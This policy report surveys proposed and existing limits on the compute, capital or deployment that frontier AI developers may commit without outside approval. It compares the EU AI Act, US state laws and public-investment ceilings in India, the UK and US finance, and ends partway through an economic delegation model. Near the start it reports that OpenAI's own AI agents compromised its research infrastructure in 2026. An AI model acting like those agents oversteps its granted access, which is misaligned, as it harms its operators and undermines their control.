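# Limits on how much compute, capital or deployment a frontier AI developer may commit without external approval

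## What a commitment limit is, and what the law requires today

A commitment limit lets an organisation act alone up to a stated amount and requires outside approval for anything above it. Governments have long set such limits for companies they own. In AI policy, the limit would apply to frontier developers, the small group of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable models. It would cap how much computing power or money a developer may commit, or how widely it may release a model, without outside approval.

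When a developer starts a training run, it commits chips for months and a large sum of money before anyone, including its own engineers, knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The question is whether the company may make that decision alone, and the same question arises when it signs a contract for a data centre or puts a model on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart some of its training work. On 20 July, after finding that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and then brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

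### Compute, training and deployment

In rules about AI, "compute" usually means the amount of calculation that goes into a model, though it can also mean the chips themselves. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. People often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is then the car's speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of state AI laws by a Washington think tank, defines the unit as operations per second. The difference matters because a ceiling in FLOP limits the total number of operations, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year can reach it just as a fast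 one can in a month.

The numbers 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP recur in the law. A developer with 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. To perform 10^26 in the same time, it would need 100,000 of these chips.

Training produces a model by passing a very large body of data through it and adjusting its internal values. There is no agreed way to count the compute this uses. Most estimates cover only the final "pre-training" run, as the compute-thresholds article explains, and leave out earlier test runs and later refinement. The EU counts cumulatively and includes refinement and the generation of artificial training data, so one model can have two different totals.

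Deployment means making the finished model available to users, and inference means running it to get answers. A single answer takes very little compute, but inference for hundreds of millions of users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training did. A limit on training compute may therefore not cover most of the compute a popular model uses over its lifetime. A developer can also run inference for its own purposes, such as writing the code for its next model, without releasing anything.

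### The five parts of a limit

Any commitment limit has to specify a quantity, a base, a ceiling, an approver and a consequence. For example, a hypothetical rule might bar a developer from using more than three times the training compute of its largest earlier model unless a national regulator agrees, and take away its right to release the new model if it goes ahead anyway. The quantity is training compute, the base is the amount used for the largest earlier model, and the ceiling is three times that amount. A company whose largest model took 10^26 FLOP could therefore use up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP without approval. The approver is the regulator, and the consequence is losing the right to release the model.

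A commitment limit does not need a separate base if its ceiling is a fixed number. It does need an approver, because without one it is a flat cap. It also needs a consequence for breaking it, or compliance is voluntary.

Most thresholds in AI law are weaker than an approval requirement. They trigger a duty to notify, a duty to test, or an official's power to intervene later. The difference is clearest when the regulator does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff. If the law requires approval, the developer can't start the run. If it requires notice, the developer can start once it has notified the regulator. If it requires testing, the developer runs the tests and decides for itself how to respond, unless the law bars release after a bad result. If the regulator only has the power to stop a run, the run continues, and any later order comes after the developer has spent the money.

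The compute-thresholds article favours the weaker uses of a threshold, treating it as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Training compute is measurable and a developer can estimate it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Legislators have so far used thresholds in much the same way.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act combines a relatively low threshold with the strongest powers of any rule considered here. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives this figure, after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act.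 The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances, and it may well have to. The compute-thresholds article cites estimates that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, developers could then achieve with 10^25 FLOP what requires 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes from the Act's recitals that training takes considerable planning, so a provider should know that it will cross the threshold before the model is complete. The Commission may therefore be notified while training is still under way, but nothing in Article 52 makes the provider wait for a reply. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic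 risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may reject that argument, but this dispute concerns how the model is classified, not whether the provider may train it.

*Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents.

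These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to the model, require measures against risk, and impose fines. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission seems in no hurry to use that power. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the tool of first choice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company offers commitments in a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

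The powers of restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market, which does not include models in training. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, duties can apply to a model used internally if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that kept a model strictly for its own research would have a good argument that these duties did not apply.

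### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have approved laws on frontier models, with much the same requirements. The developer must write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions where needed), assess the risk of catastrophe from its models and take measures to reduce that risk. CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found these duties in every framework it examined.

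California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) combines the same compute threshold with a test of company size. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026). Illinois' SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved, has a similar structure.

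The states differ most over outside evaluation. In July 2025, California's legislators added a requirement that developers retain a third-party evaluator, but they later removed it. New York's legislators dropped their own version after fierce opposition. Both states require a developer only to disclose whether it used an evaluator. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory, though CSIS describes the outside party's role as that of an evaluator rather than a licensing authority.

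California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills that CSIS compares from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes this requirement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and it has no compute threshold. Each company promises four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates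 no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The board committee, which most resembles an approver among the four, sits inside the company, and its task is to receive reports and make sure that managers fix the problems. An outside auditor who finds the controls inadequate reports to that same committee.

| Rule | Threshold | Dates | Main duties | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
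| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute; the Commission can also designate models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Notify within two weeks; evaluate the model; reduce risk; report serious incidents | Notice, testing and a later power to stop |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Signed September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce risk; report incidents on a timetable set by severity | Disclosure, risk assessment and incident notice |
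| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a test of company size | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure, risk assessment and incident notice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, on the pattern of the other two states | Recently approved as of June 2026 | Safety framework, risk assessment and compulsory third-party evaluation | Disclosure and outside evaluation |
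| White House accord | None; covers the six signatories | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audit, board committee | Voluntary audit |

### Whether anyone has to ask first

None of these five rules requires a developer to get approval before committing compute or capital. The text of the Act makes this clear for the EU. The evidence for the states is weaker because it rests largely on CSIS's comparison, which ends in June. Still, a licence to train would have been the most conspicuous item in any such comparison, and even the milder shutdown duty in SB 1047 never became law. The accord consists of promises about internal controls and audits. No rule in the table limits what a developer may spend or borrow. California's revenue figure determines which companies have duties and does not restrict their investment.

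The Commission's power to pull a model from the European market gives companies a reason to consult the Commission before spending heavily on training. This influence may be considerable, but a company remains free to ignore it and take the risk.

The US federal government came closest to requiring approval in June and July 2026, when officials made ad hoc arrangements to have a say in particular model releases. The June executive order went less far. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. CSIS describes the arrangement as voluntary.

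There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most developed House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would apply earlier than the EU's, during training itself, but a developer could start any run it liked until the Secretary found such a risk. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it in November. The additions include disclosure and audit duties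 for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Senate negotiators have also drafted a provision that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This would amount to an approval requirement if developers had to wait for an answer before releasing a model, but not if they could release it unless someone objected. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In this report's terms, that is a ceiling of zero, with an approver that has yet to be created.

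### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

One of the developers proposed limiting growth at the frontier before any of these laws existed. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post about artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans), suggested that it may at some point be important to get independent review before starting to train new systems. It also suggested that the most advanced efforts might agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

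In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed that leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deployed their models. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could follow. Developers below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

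The two posts contain most of the parts of a commitment limit but do not fully connect them. They name the quantities to be limited (compute and capability), the base from which growth would be counted (the level already reached) and an outside body, but they give no figure for the ceiling. The cap on growth is an agreement among developers, with no procedure for approving an exception. The international authority has powers over deployment but no stated duty to approve a training run before it starts. "Independent review" before training is the closest to such approval, but the post does not say whether a reviewer could refuse.

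Whether a limit applies to compute or capability also matters, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins but can measure the model's capability only once there is a model to test. A yearly limit on capability would therefore be hard to apply as an approval rule for training, unless someone could forecast capability accurately enough to justify refusing a run.

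OpenAI has since returned to part of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national rules and for shared safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop. The federal requirements he lists include testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He does not propose limiting compute or requiring companies to get anyone's permission before training a model.

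## How public investment rules limit what can be committed without approval

OpenAI's 2023 proposals left open the size of a ceiling and the procedure for exceeding it. Governments have worked out both in detail for public money and for firms that look after other people's savings. India and the UK give each state company or department a ceiling and require approval above it. American rules for local treasurers, banks and insurers rely more on fixed percentages, with few ways to request a higher limit.

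### India's state companies

India's central government owns companies in oil, power, steel and many other industries. Since 1997 it has let the boards of the more successful ones invest on their own authority up to a ceiling. According to Business Standard, the scheme began with nine companies, called Navratnas ("nine gems"), which the government hoped to turn into "global giants". Smaller profitable companies became Miniratnas, which have two categories, and the government later added a Maharatna tier for the largest companies.

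The best-known ceilings apply to joint ventures, in which a state company buys shares in a new business, usually alongside a partner. A board may put up to 15 percent of the company's net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) into one project, but no more than a fixed rupee amount. The Ministry of Heavy Industries and Public Enterprises told parliament that this amount is Rs 5,000 crore (a crore is ten million) for a Maharatna, Rs 1,000 crore for a Navratna, Rs 500 crore for a Category I Miniratna and Rs 250 crore for a Category II Miniratna.

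Suppose a company has a net worth of Rs 20,000 crore, or roughly $2 billion. What its board may invest in one joint venture depends heavily on its status (amounts in Rs crore):

| Status | 15 percent of net worth | Rupee ceiling | Limit for one project | Limit as a share of net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharatna | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
| Navratna | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Miniratna, Category I | 3,000 | 500 | 500 | 2.5% |
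| Miniratna, Category II | 3,000 | 250 | 250 | 1.25% |

In this example, a Maharatna board can commit twelve times as much as the board of a Category II Miniratna with the same balance sheet. Only the Maharatna's limit is set by the percentage of net worth. The rupee ceiling becomes the limit once net worth passes about Rs 6,700 crore for a Navratna and about Rs 33,300 crore for a Maharatna.

The rules also cap the total of all these investments. The Department of Public Enterprises, which writes them, set the cap for Navratnas at 30 percent of net worth in 2005. The same percentage applies to Maharatnas, whose total also includes mergers and acquisitions, according to another answer from the Ministry of Heavy Industries and Public Enterprises. For the company in the example, the cap is Rs 6,000 crore, which a Maharatna would reach with two projects of the maximum size and a Navratna with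 six. After that, even a Rs 50 crore venture would need the government's approval.

Each of the three ceilings covers a weakness in the others. If only the rupee amount applied, a Navratna with a net worth of Rs 1,500 crore could invest two-thirds of it in a single venture. If only the percentage applied, a very large company could commit a huge sum of public money without outside approval. Without the overall ceiling, a board could stay within the limit on every project and still commit the company's entire net worth by the seventh project.

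Navratna and Maharatna boards face no monetary ceiling on building or re-equipping their companies' own plants. A Navratna can therefore build a Rs 5,000 crore plant on its own authority, but it needs approval to put Rs 1,100 crore into a joint venture. One possible reason is that a company controls its own plant but may have to share control of a joint venture. Miniratna boards do face a ceiling on plant spending under the Department of Public Enterprises rules of 2005. A Category I company may spend up to the lesser of Rs 500 crore and its net worth, and a Category II company up to the lesser of Rs 250 crore and half its net worth.

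The government has raised the ceilings over time. An earlier Department of Public Enterprises text limited joint ventures to Rs 200 crore and 5 percent of net worth for one project, and 15 percent of net worth for all projects combined. When a company funded a subsidiary's investment in another venture, the percentages applied to the parent company, which made it harder to avoid the limits through a subsidiary.

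Some of the current ceilings are old. Rs 1,000 crore buys much less than it did in 2005, so a Navratna can now commit less in real terms without approval, even though nobody decided to lower the limit. Department of Public Enterprises' *Delegation of Financial and operational autonomy to Miniratna CPSEs* (2026), issued in June, describes itself as a consolidation of existing guidelines "for ease of reference", which suggests that officials were tidying the rules rather than changing the amounts. Boards also face conditions other than the ceilings. The department's index lists an August 2016 memorandum on how boards should exercise their joint-venture powers.

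### How a company gains or loses its status

To qualify as a Miniratna, a company must have made a profit for three consecutive years and have a positive net worth. Category I also requires a pre-tax profit of at least Rs 30 crore in one of those years. The Department of Public Enterprises further requires that the company has not defaulted on government loans, does not depend on the state budget or government guarantees, and appoints at least three outside directors before using its new powers.

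Maharatna status is much harder to obtain. A company must already be a Navratna, be listed on an Indian stock exchange and have significant international operations. It must also meet minimums for average turnover, net worth and profit over three years. The original minimums included a net worth of Rs 15,000 crore and a profit of Rs 5,000 crore. The Deccan Herald reported that the government lowered these to Rs 10,000 crore and Rs 2,500 crore after ministries asked for changes. These were the ministries that oversee state companies, and they had lobbied for those companies to be supervised less closely.

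The Department of Public Enterprises' *Consolidated guidelines on review of the performance of Navratna and Miniratna enterprises* (2026) sets out who decides whether a company gains or loses Navratna status. A committee headed by the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, recommends granting or withdrawing the status. The minister for public enterprises then decides, and any disagreement goes to the Cabinet. For a Miniratna, the company's own ministry handles the withdrawal. Committees review each company's status every three years.

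The percentage ceilings respond in less than three years when a company gets into trouble, because they fall with its net worth. If losses cut a Maharatna's net worth from Rs 20,000 crore to Rs 12,000 crore, its limit for one project drops from Rs 3,000 crore to Rs 1,800 crore. A Navratna with the same losses would keep its Rs 1,000 crore limit.

Between reviews, the boards are mainly responsible for monitoring performance. The Department of Public Enterprises' *Consolidated guidelines on Monitoring the performance of Navratna and Miniratna CPSEs* (2026) adds assessments, preferably quarterly, by a team that includes the ministry's top official, the company's chief executive and an outside expert. The chief executive's role in assessing the company may be tolerable because the government owns it and can replace its managers. A regulator of a private AI developer would not normally have that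 option.

### The UK Treasury's delegated limits

British government departments formally need consent from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, for everything they spend. The Treasury once approved every line of expenditure, according to *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), by the Treasury's own Office for Value for Money. The Treasury now sends each department a letter setting "delegated authority limits", below which the department can usually spend without asking.

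The limits vary widely between departments. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence could commit £800 million to a project's running costs and £1 billion to its capital costs, such as buildings and equipment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could commit £30 million to running costs and £300 million to capital costs. The Treasury set its own limits at £15 million for each. Most departments were due to receive higher limits for 2026–27, and HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026) announced the new letters in April.

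The Treasury has also changed how it sets the limits. The new limits start from a percentage of a department's budget, with an absolute minimum and maximum. They are supposed to reflect how well the department manages money and delivers results, the long-term risks it faces, and how openly it shares data. As in India, an organisation can earn more freedom, but the British criteria are closer to measuring whether the department makes sound spending decisions, which is what the Treasury needs to know.

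A department could easily evade a spending limit if it could choose how to count a project's cost, so HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) requires it to count the cost over the project's whole life, including tax. For a contract with optional purchases, it must count the most it could spend. If more than one limit applies, the department must use the lowest. If any element of a project exceeds its limit, the department should submit the whole project for approval.

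Under the November 2025 limits, a research computer that cost £250 million to build and £8 million a year to run for ten years would have needed Treasury approval for the entire project. The science department could have approved the construction itself, but the running costs would have totalled £80 million, well above its £30 million limit. If the department had counted each year's running costs separately, it would not have needed Treasury approval.

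Costs may also rise after a project starts. A department that crosses its limit midway must seek consent for the whole cost, including what it has already spent. The Treasury can still refuse, but doing so is harder than at the start because it means abandoning a half-finished project.

The Treasury defines "commitment" broadly to try to avoid being forced into approving spending. A department may need consent before it names a preferred bidder, enters negotiations without an agreed mandate or announces a policy, because each of these makes it harder for ministers to refuse the money later. Consent must be in writing, and a department cannot treat silence as agreement.

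Large projects usually need approval more than once. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process* (2026) describes three stages: a strategic case that compares options, an outline case that sets out a preferred option and its finances, and a full case once the department has completed procurement. The Treasury can refuse at any stage, and has more information at each one. For simpler projects within a programme it has already approved, it may delegate the decision to the department.

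### Novel spending needs consent at any size

Some spending falls outside the delegated limits. HM Treasury's *Managing public money*, the handbook that governs public spending, requires a department to get consent for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", even if it costs very little. Spending is repercussive if it could set a precedent or create pressure for more spending elsewhere in government. For instance, a small payment to one group of workers may lead many others to expect the same.

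HM Treasury's revised guidance of April 2026 defines novelty relative to the organisation. Buying military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but would be novel for the Department for Transport. Unusual financial arrangements and spending in a policy area where a department has no experience generally need consent. A pilot that may lead to significant further spending also needs it, even if the pilot itself is cheap. "Significant changes to scale, scope or targeting of existing activity" are also likely to count as novel, so a department may need consent to greatly expand something it already does.

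This definition is broad, and the Treasury seems aware that it could stifle useful experiments. It tells departments that they "can and should innovate", and that a new way of delivering an existing service may not need consent if it costs less than the limit. Whether a particular change needs consent is a matter of judgment.

The accounting officer, the department's most senior official, makes that judgment and answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. So the person who wants to spend the money also decides whether the department must seek approval. The main safeguard is that auditors review these decisions afterwards, and the National Audit Office can direct a department to seek retrospective approval if its official got one wrong. If the department and the Treasury disagree about whether something is novel, contentious or repercussive, the Treasury's view prevails.

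Spending without the necessary consent is "irregular". The Treasury can approve it retrospectively, but only if it would have approved the spending anyway and the department is taking steps to prevent a repeat. If the Treasury refuses, auditors may qualify the department's accounts and a parliamentary committee may question the official in public. Where an act of Parliament specifically requires Treasury consent, spending without it is unlawful, even if the Treasury approves it later.

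The rules also relax the approval requirement for some payments once a precedent exists. HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance*, updated in August 2026, covers payments that fall outside the strict terms of a legal scheme but fit its intent. A department normally needs Treasury consent the first time it makes such a payment. It can then make further payments strictly consistent with that precedent on its own authority, as long as it notifies the Treasury immediately. If the Treasury thinks a later payment does not match the precedent, the department has to seek approval.

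### What happens when the ceiling is too low

The British reforms followed complaints that departments had to seek approval too often. The strongest example is the housing ministry, which had a limit of £10 million for day-to-day spending in 2023–24. The Office for Value for Money found that 94 percent of the ministry's activity needed Treasury approval under that limit. The process often added six weeks or more, and the office found no evidence that the extra control added value. Treasury officials also spent time on small cases that they could have spent on large ones. Under HM Treasury's template delegation letter, public bodies can expect an answer within 28 days of submitting a business case, but delays add up when a project needs many approvals. A group of eight technology programmes at the tax authority went through as many as 40 approval and assurance points.

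In 2024, the Cabinet Office received 246 requests to hire temporary staff for more than £1,000 a day and approved every one. The Office for Value for Money takes this as evidence that departments were already making these decisions competently. That may be right, but the figures don't prove it, because some managers may never have submitted requests they expected the Cabinet Office to reject, and those decisions leave no record. The housing ministry's experience is better evidence, because a ceiling that catches 94 percent of an organisation's activity plainly isn't limited to unusual cases.

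The Treasury responded by raising the limits while keeping the right to lower them again. If a department performs badly, the Treasury can temporarily bring back some controls and may tell Parliament and the auditors. In more serious cases, it can reopen the department's budget.

### Percentage caps in American finance

California lets cities, counties and other local bodies invest money they don't need immediately, but section 53601 of its Government Code restricts what they can buy. Long-standing caps, measured as a share of the money an agency has available to invest, include 40 percent for bankers' acceptances (short-term debts that a bank promises to pay), 30 percent for medium-term corporate notes and 20 percent for mutual funds. US Treasury bonds have no cap. A city with $500 million to invest could put up to $150 million into corporate notes.

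The city council cannot vote to exceed the percentage caps for these asset classes, so they are flat caps rather than commitment limits. They also apply only on the day of purchase. If the city spends other money and the share held in corporate notes rises to 35 percent of what is left, it has not broken the law.

Unless the section sets another limit for a type of investment, an agency's staff need express authority from the governing body, such as the city council or county board, to buy anything with more than five years left to run. The governing body can authorise a particular investment or approve, at least three months before the purchase, an investment programme that includes it. The rule limits the agency's exposure to rising interest rates. If rates rise from 4 to 5 percent, a five-year bond paying 4 percent loses about 4 percent of its market value, while a 30-year bond loses about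 15 percent. An agency that suddenly needs cash would have to sell at that loss. In an extreme case, Orange County filed for bankruptcy in 1994 after its treasurer borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates and lost more than $1.5 billion.

The U.S. Code's *Lending limits* section (12 USC 84) restricts how much a national bank can lend to one borrower, to keep it from relying too heavily on a single customer. Loans not fully secured by collateral are capped at 15 percent of the bank's "unimpaired capital and unimpaired surplus", which is roughly the capital that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. The section allows a further 10 percent for loans fully secured by collateral that the bank could readily sell.

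A bank with $10 billion of capital could therefore lend $1.5 billion to one company without security. If the company repaid nothing, the bank would lose 15 percent of its capital, a painful loss but one it could survive. Seven such borrowers would have to repay nothing to wipe out the bank's capital. The cap works well if borrowers fail independently, but much less well in a property crash or a recession, when many fail together.

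The Federal Register (1995) traces the limit to the Currency Act of 1863 and notes that Congress raised it from 10 to 15 percent in 1982. Much of the regulation concerns who counts as one borrower. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations treats separate borrowers as one in some cases, such as when a loan to one directly benefits another or when both belong to a common enterprise. Without such tests, a customer could borrow up to the 15 percent limit through each of several companies.

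The lending limit is "separate and independent" from the limits on what a bank may invest in, according to the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rules deliberately let a bank lend a company the full amount allowed and also hold that company's bonds up to a separate maximum, so its total exposure to the company can exceed either limit. The UK Treasury's rule that the lower of two limits applies would prevent this, but would also make it harder for banks to finance large companies.

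Federal regulators can approve somewhat higher limits for well-run banks on certain loans, such as those to small businesses, but a bank has no general right to ask for permission to exceed the cap. Directors who knowingly approve an unlawful loan can be personally liable for the losses it causes.

Insurance law is more permissive about unfamiliar investments. American states list the kinds of assets that insurers may hold, often with a cap for each, so that insurers can pay claims when they fall due. Because legislators cannot foresee every sound investment, most states add a "basket" clause, which lets an insurer put a small share of its assets into unlisted investments or exceed the cap on a listed one. The share varies by state and type of insurer, but is commonly between a few percent and about a tenth. The insurer needs no approval for investments within the basket, although it still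 may not buy anything that the law expressly prohibits.

| Rule | Base | Ceiling | Who can approve more | Main exception | Loss it is meant to contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian joint-venture limits | Company's net worth | 15% or a rupee amount per project; 30% overall | The government | Higher ceilings for higher tiers | Public money lost on bad ventures |
| UK delegated limits | Department's budget | An amount set for each department | HM Treasury | Novel, contentious or repercussive spending has no allowance | Unplanned costs to taxpayers; loss of Parliament's control |
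| California section 53601 | Agency's investable money | A percentage for each asset class; five years' maturity | Governing body, for maturity only | Some assets have no percentage cap | Loss of local funds, or lack of cash when needed |
| Bank lending limit | Bank's capital and surplus | 15% to one borrower | Regulators, for a few loan types | Further 10% for well-secured loans | Failure of a bank because one borrower defaults |
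| Insurers' basket clauses | Insurer's assets | A small percentage, set by state | Usually nobody | The basket is itself the exception | Inability to pay policyholders |

### Design features that recur

Using the lower of two ceilings is the simplest of these ideas to copy. An AI rule could limit a developer to a multiple of the compute it used for its last model or a fixed number of operations, whichever is lower. The multiple would stop a newcomer from making a sudden leap, and the fixed number would stop the largest developer from growing without review because it was already large. But a fixed number goes out of date, as the Navratna ceiling has, and algorithmic progress would erode a compute ceiling much faster than inflation erodes a rupee one.

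An aggregate cap matters most when an organisation can divide a large commitment into small ones. India's 30 percent ceiling limits the total directly. In the UK, the budget that Parliament votes each year limits a department's total spending, even if every project stays below its own limit. The bank lending limit doesn't cap the number of large borrowers, so it offers less protection when many of them fail together. A developer facing a limit on each training run could likewise start several smaller runs.

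Tiers that must be earned let a regulator concentrate on the organisations it trusts least, but choosing the test is difficult. India mostly rewards profit and size, which are easy to verify but show only indirectly whether a board invests wisely. Applied to frontier developers, the same test would give the most freedom to the company with the most revenue, whatever its safety record. The UK's criteria are more relevant, but they depend on the Treasury's judgment of each department, and a department that disagrees has little recourse.

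The rules differ on novelty. An insurer can make a new kind of investment without approval if it is small, while a British government department needs approval for anything novel, however small. Each rule makes sense for the losses it is meant to contain. An insurer that puts 2 percent of its assets into an unusual investment can usually lose no more than that 2 percent. A department that makes one unusual payment may end up owing the same to thousands of people, so the size of the first payment is a poor guide to the eventual cost.

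The risk from a new kind of AI model seems closer to the one a government department faces than the one an insurer faces, because the model could do more harm than the developer spent on it. For the same reason, limits based on net worth or bank capital would suit AI models poorly. This is a reason to require approval for novel models whatever they cost, but the British version of that rule depends on an official who answers to Parliament and on auditors who can see the accounts. A developer that judged the novelty of its own models, with nobody checking, would have a strong incentive to say they were not novel.

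## When a ceiling with an approval step beats a flat cap or full control

A developer has an incentive to misjudge its own models, but it knows far more about them than a regulator does. A regulator that makes every decision has to do without that knowledge or pay to acquire it, while a developer left to decide alone will commit more than the regulator would like. Economists call this a delegation problem and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly for companies that allocate money to their divisions and for regulated monopolies. Their results help explain when an approval step is worthwhile and how high the ceiling should be.

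### The delegation problem

In a delegation problem, a principal has authority over a decision and an agent has the information needed to make it well. Here the principal is a regulator, and the agent is an AI developer that would choose a larger training run than the regulator would, even if both knew the same facts. Bengt Holmström set out the general problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980).

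The regulator can't rely on the developer to say how large the run should be, because the developer would exaggerate. In these models the regulator also can't use payments or fines to make honesty worthwhile, so it can only decide which choices to permit and let the developer pick its favourite. In 1977 Holmström worked through an example in which each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred outcome, and found that the best set of permitted choices was an unbroken range. A flat cap is such a range, running from zero to the cap.

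Alonso and Matouschek (2008) solve the problem more generally in *Optimal delegation*. They assume that the principal can commit to not changing the permitted set after seeing what the agent picks. They find that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, the principal may do better with gaps in the range, for instance by permitting small and large commitments but nothing in between.

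*Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2021) gives conditions under which a flat price cap is the best available rule for a monopoly when only the company knows its costs and the regulator can neither tax nor subsidise it. Depending on the conditions, the cap should be either high enough for every company to operate or so low that high-cost companies shut down. A regulator setting a flat cap on compute would similarly have to choose whether to rule out some worthwhile models in order to restrain the rest.

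A regulator may not be able to bind itself fully. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, studied a principal with only partial power to commit. In their model, the best arrangement is sometimes a threshold below which the agent chooses freely and sometimes no discretion at all. If the agent's bias is small, the threshold is best for any smooth distribution of the unknown facts.

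### An illustration: no cap and a flat cap

A small example makes it possible to compare the options. The numbers are an illustration and do not estimate anything about real developers.

Suppose every project has a right scale, s, between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, 0.4 stands for 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer knows s, but the regulator knows only that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The developer wants a scale of (1+k)s, where k measures how far it overreaches. With k = 0.5, it wants 50 percent more than the right scale.

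The regulator's loss is the square of the gap between the actual scale and s, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The developer's loss is the square of the gap between the actual scale and the scale it wants.

With no cap, the developer picks (1+k)s and overshoots by ks, so the regulator's loss is k²s². The average of s² over the range from 0 to 1 is one third, so the expected loss is k²/3, or 0.083 when k = 0.5. If the regulator instead took full control and fixed every project at 0.5 without investigating any of them, its expected loss would be exactly the same as with no cap and k = 0.5.

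Now suppose the regulator sets a flat cap, c. A developer that wants less than c is unaffected. One that wants more stops at c, which happens whenever s is above c/(1+k). Changing the cap slightly therefore matters only for projects with s between c/(1+k) and 1. The regulator is in effect choosing one scale for that whole group, and the single number with the smallest average squared error is the group's average. Because all values of s are equally likely, the average is the midpoint:

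c = ½ × [c/(1+k) + 1]

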